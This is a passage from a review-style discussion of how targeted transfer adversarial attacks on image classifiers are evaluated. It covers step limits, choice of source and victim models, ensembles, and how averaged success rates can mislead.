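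More steps help only some attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that, with cross-entropy, random resizing and padding alone produced substantial targeted transfer, whereas momentum or gradient smoothing alone left the rate nearly as low as before. They suggest that the random changes at each step keep the perturbation from fitting details peculiar to the source model. If so, each additional step helps because it tests the perturbation on another version of the image. This is consistent with the results of Sharma and colleagues, where the 2017 winners' attack, which lacked this randomness, barely transferred even after 1,000 steps.

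The cap therefore makes a randomised attack look weaker than it is, but it probably does not explain the low rates reported in 2016. Liu and colleagues ran their attack for 100 steps, by which point the loss had levelled off, and the attack did not alter the image at random.

The step size matters much less. Zhao and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 5. Larger steps usually did slightly better, but the logit loss gave the best results at every size.

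### A common cap or a run to convergence

One reason to cap the number of steps is computing time. On one GPU, Zhao and colleagues needed about a second per image for 100 steps. At that speed, attacking the 1,000 competition images with one source model takes a little over three minutes at 20 steps and about 50 minutes at 300. This is manageable for a single attack, but comparing 20 attacks with four source models would take nearly three days at 300 steps.

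A cap also gives every method the same number of updates, which makes a comparison look fair even though the computation per update can differ greatly. The averaged attack of Wu and colleagues computes 20 gradients at each step, so 20 of its steps take as many gradients as 400 ordinary ones. Researchers who want to equalize computation should fix the number of gradients instead. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of transfer attacks, recommends that papers state how much computation each method uses, because many recent attacks gain their advantage by evaluating several copies of the image.

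Zhao and colleagues argue against the cap because comparing attacks before they converge can rank them in the wrong order. Using three Inception-type networks and three ResNets, they built images on five networks at a time and tested them on the sixth. After 20 steps, the average success rate was 51.6% for cross-entropy and 56.8% for Po+Trip, the loss with the self-adjusting gradient. After 100 steps, cross-entropy was ahead, with 87.7% against 84.4% for Po+Trip. They add that a real attacker has no reason to stop early. That is a strong argument about security, but it doesn't apply when the task includes a deadline, as it did in the 2017 competition.

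Running to convergence is also difficult in practice, because the success rate on the victim has no obvious end point. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the logit attack's rate rose nine points between steps 100 and 300 and may still have been rising. On some pairs the rate falls with extra steps, as with cross-entropy from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121. A researcher who picks the best step count for each victim uses information that an attacker without access to the victim would not have.

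Reporting the rate at several step counts chosen in advance, as Zhao and colleagues do in their tables, seems better than either extreme. It adds almost no computation, because a 300-step run already passes through steps 20 and 100, and the researcher only has to save the images at those points and test them on the victim models. Readers can also compare the results with older papers that stopped at 20 steps.

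### Different pairs, different rates

The choice of source and victim models can change the success rate more than any of the settings discussed so far. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, the baseline attacks ran for 200 steps at a perturbation budget of 16 on the competition images, with random targets, and used momentum, smoothing, and random resizing and padding. Each cell gives the targeted success rate (%) with cross-entropy and then with the logit loss, before any fine-tuning.

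| Source | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.9 / 9.1 | 44.9 / 70.0 | – | 30.5 / 61.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.3 / 7.8 | – | 19.0 / 42.6 | 11.3 / 37.1 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.5 / 11.6 | 0.3 / 10.2 | – |
| Inception v3 | – | 2.1 / 4.1 | 1.8 / 2.4 | 1.5 / 2.2 |

The same cross-entropy attack from ResNet-50 has a targeted success rate of 3.9% on Inception v3 and 44.9% on DenseNet-121. The rate also depends on which model of a pair is the source. Images built on ResNet-50 hit the target on VGG-16 about 100 times as often as images built on VGG-16 do on ResNet-50.

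Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with the same four types of network. They point to the skip connections in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which carry signals past some of the layers. Earlier work had found that these connections make it easier to build images that transfer. They also suggest that Inception v3 is a hard victim because its design is more complicated. Neither explanation comes from an experiment that changes only the feature in question. VGG-16 is a poor source in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, as the VGGs of Wu and colleagues were, whereas Su and colleagues had found VGGs to be the best sources. This VGG-16 has batch normalisation, like those of Wu and colleagues, so the result is a little more evidence that VGGs with and without it behave differently.

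Targeted success rates vary even more across a wider set of victims. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon built images on ResNet-50 for 300 steps at a budget of 16. They started from 1,000 validation photographs, one from each of 1,000 classes, and used each class as a target exactly once. The victims included CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which classifies a photograph by finding the label whose text fits it best. They also replaced the source with ResNet-50s adversarially trained to withstand very small perturbations. The table shows targeted success rates in per cent for six of their ten victims.

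| Source ResNet-50 and loss | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 v2 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 40.5 | 10.6 | 9.6 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary, logit | 77.9 | 43.6 | 40.0 | 15.3 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Slightly robust (0.1), logit | 84.0 | 73.1 | 78.8 | 64.5 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| More robust (1), logit | 67.0 | 55.0 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

With an ordinary source and cross-entropy, the targeted transfer rate runs from chance level on CLIP to 40.5% on DenseNet-121. The rate is lower on ResNet-50 v2, a revision of the source's design, than on Inception v3, so a shared architecture family does not guarantee transfer. The best source depends on the victim. A slightly robust ResNet-50 is best against the four convolutional networks in the table, and a more robust one is best against ViT and CLIP. As Springer and colleagues point out, an attacker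 who does not know the victim's architecture has to choose a compromise between them.

Training can therefore matter as much as architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested transfer between an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one. In untargeted tests at a budget of 4, plain adversarial images built on the ordinary network fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and those built on the robust network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

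Studies can report different rates for the same named pair of networks. With 300 steps and a budget of 16, the logit attack from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 hit the target on 62.7% of images according to Zhao and colleagues, 40.0% according to Springer and colleagues and 22.8% according to Wang, Ge and colleagues. The three studies used different photographs or prepared them differently. Wang, Ge and colleagues' default attack also uses momentum without random resizing. The networks may differ too, because a name such as "ResNet-50" covers several sets of trained weights. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend the newer weights in a popular software library, which they note are more robust and were trained with stronger image alterations. A paper should therefore state which weights it used as well as the architecture.

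A high success rate can also result from a component that source and victim share. Wang, Zheng and colleagues placed different purifiers, which try to clean an image, in front of the same ResNet-50 classifier. Their attack, built through one purifier with 40 steps and a budget of 16, hit the target on an average of 82.3% of images across eight other purifiers and the bare classifier. They kept the classifier fixed to isolate the purifiers, and showed that sharing it does not guarantee success. In an untargeted test at a budget of 4, images built through a simple blurring filter fooled one of the stronger purifiers only 7.4% of the time. Still, the 82.3% measures transfer between purifiers, not to another classifier.

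### Ensembles with and without a relative

Attacking several source models at once raises the rate, but the size of the gain depends on the models. In Zhao and colleagues' ensemble tests on Inception-type networks and ResNets, the three losses reached average rates of 84.4% to 88.1% after 100 steps, too similar to show which loss is better. Every victim in that test had close relatives among the five source models.

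They therefore ran a harder version with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3, building images on three networks and testing them on the fourth. The logit loss was far ahead of the others, and both it and cross-entropy did much better than with a single source. Po+Trip did even worse in some cases, possibly because its settings did not suit this harder test. Inception v3 was again the hardest victim. The setting is described as having no overlap in architecture. It is stricter than the first test, but ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 both have the skip connections that Zhao and colleagues use to explain transfer, so when either is the victim, one of the sources is a related network.

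They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, with an ensemble of all four networks. They used 100 photographs that the service had labelled correctly and counted a success if the target class, or a label close in meaning, appeared among its top ten answers. The logit attack succeeded on 18 images, compared with 7 for cross-entropy and 8 for Po+Trip. The true class disappeared from the list for 44 to 51 images, depending on the attack. Liu and colleagues had also scored 18% on Clarifai with an ensemble, at roughly twice the RMSD that a budget of 16 allows. The two figures match partly by coincidence, since the services and the judging differ and each figure rests on only 100 images.

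### What an average over victims hides

The 12 cross-entropy rates in the matrix from *Two Heads Are Better Than One* average 9.8%, but their median is only 2.2%. Eight of the 12 pairs are below 4%, and the pair from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 accounts for 38% of the sum of the rates. The average falls to 6.7% without that pair and rises to 26.4% if ResNet-50 is the only source.

Averages also make papers hard to compare. In 2021, Yang and colleagues reported an average below 2% for the best gradient-based attacks over their six victims, while Zhao and colleagues reported 22.7% for a gradient-based attack over their 12 pairs. The two groups used different victims and ran the attacks differently, and we can't tell from the averages alone how much each difference contributed.

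The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues shows the same problem with newer attacks. They used ResNet-50 to perturb the 1,000 competition images, resized to 224 pixels, with a budget of 16 and a step size of 1.6. They ran untargeted attacks for 10 steps and targeted ones for 300, which allows for the slower convergence of targeted attacks. They tested each attack on the source model, seven other ordinary networks (three convolutional and four transformers) and five defended systems, and averaged all 13 results.

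The table breaks that average into its parts for five attacks, with targeted success rates in per cent. SU is the self-universality attack, which also optimises a random crop of the image. The Everywhere Attack is by Zeng and colleagues. CFM mixes the model's internal signals for the altered image with those for other photographs, and L2T transforms the image before each gradient. The denoiser is the defence by Liao and colleagues that won the 2017 competition.

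| Attack | Reported average | Source model | Seven other networks | Denoiser | Other four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 10.8 | 100.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Logit loss | 14.8 | 57.2 | 14.6 | 32.6 | 0.1 |
| CFM | 37.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 54.2 | 0.4 |
| Everywhere Attack | 41.3 | 99.8 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 0.6 |
| L2T | 56.6 | 100.0 | 77.6 | 86.8 | 1.5 |

Including the source model adds up to 7.7 points to an average over 13 models, which accounts for most of SU's 10.8%. The four hardest defences lower the averages. L2T reaches 77.6% on ordinary networks that the attacker never used, but its reported average is 21 points lower. The logit loss's reported average of 14.8% is close to its 14.6% on the seven ordinary networks only because the two effects happen to cancel.

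The ensemble tests contain a more extreme case. Averaging the probabilities of several source models, as Liu and colleagues did, gave a reported average targeted success rate of 26.2%. The rate was 98.9% to 99.7% on three of the convolutional networks and 40.4% on the fourth, but all four appear to have been source models, as they were in the benchmark's untargeted ensemble tests. It was 0.0% to 0.9% on the four transformers and at most 0.1% on the five defences, an average of about 0.3% over those nine systems.

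Wang, Ge and colleagues report that L2T, an untargeted method adapted to targeted attacks, beats the Everywhere Attack on all seven ordinary victim models. Their figures do not support their conclusions that attacks designed for targets generally do better than adapted untargeted methods and that the Everywhere Attack leads on nearly every model.

The benchmark's OPS row also looks wrong. On a defence that uses adversarial training, OPS is listed with a targeted success rate of 45.2%, whereas the other input-transformation attacks have 0.0% to 0.2%. Wang, Ge and colleagues give only one formula for success, and it counts any label other than the true one. Under that formula, even the plain untargeted iterative attack scores 39.7% on the same defence, presumably because the defended network makes many mistakes anyway. The OPS row may therefore count all errors, while the other rows must count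 only target hits, since an error rate would not fall to almost zero on such a network.

Adjusting each victim's transfer rate for its vulnerability would make an average easier to interpret. Wang, Zheng and colleagues do this by dividing the transfer rate by the success rate of an attack that uses the victim's own gradients. In an untargeted test among robust networks, images built on a robust ResNet-50 fooled a robust ConvNeXt-B 1.4% of the time and a robust ViT-B 8.4% of the time. Attacks that used the victims' own gradients succeeded 14.2% and 42.0% of the time, so the normalised rates are 0.10 and 0.20, and the gap between the victims shrinks from a factor of six to a factor of two. For targeted attacks on ordinary networks, the correction changes little because attacks that use the victim's own gradients nearly always succeed.

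### The same average, different images

An average over victims also doesn't show whether the same images succeed on every model. Suppose an attack hits the target on 30% of 1,000 images for each of ten victims. The same 300 images might work on all ten, or a different set of 300 might work on each. In the first case, but not the second, an attacker could test images on their own models to find ones that would probably work on an unfamiliar model.

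Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, measured this on two small datasets. They trained one source model on the handwritten digits of MNIST, together with 100 victims that differed from it only in their random starting weights. From each of 1,000 digits they made 100 adversarial versions. For each version $x'$ they computed its transfer expectation, the share of the victims on which it succeeds:

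$$E(x') = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} T_j(x')$$

Here $T_j(x')$ is 1 if the image transfers to victim $j$ and 0 otherwise. A transfer counts as targeted when the victim gives the image the same wrong label as the source.

The expectation averaged 8% for untargeted transfer and 2% for targeted transfer. It depended heavily on the digit, with a few digits transferring often and most hardly ever. The untargeted expectation had an average standard deviation of 0.02 among versions of the same digit, compared with 0.18 across all versions of all digits. The averages were higher on CIFAR-10, at 36% for untargeted transfer and 23% for targeted transfer.

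Katzir and Elovici then built matching sets of CIFAR-10 images on two source models that differed only in their starting weights. Once images that fooled no victim were excluded, the targeted outcomes from the two sources were the same in only 14% of cases, and the untargeted ones in 27%. They conclude that an attacker cannot predict whether a given image will work on a given victim. Transfer would then be of little use to an attacker who must not fail, such as someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport.

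That conclusion is probably too strong for the ImageNet attacks described here. Katzir and Elovici's method leaves each image very close to the boundary between two labels, where a slight difference between models can make the attack fail. The logit attack keeps pushing the image further into the target class for 300 steps. Katzir and Elovici's two datasets also have only ten labels each. Their measure would still be useful on ImageNet, and a benchmark that tests the same 1,000 images on every victim already has the data for it. Publishing the result for each image and victim would let readers compute the expectation for each image as well as the average for each victim.
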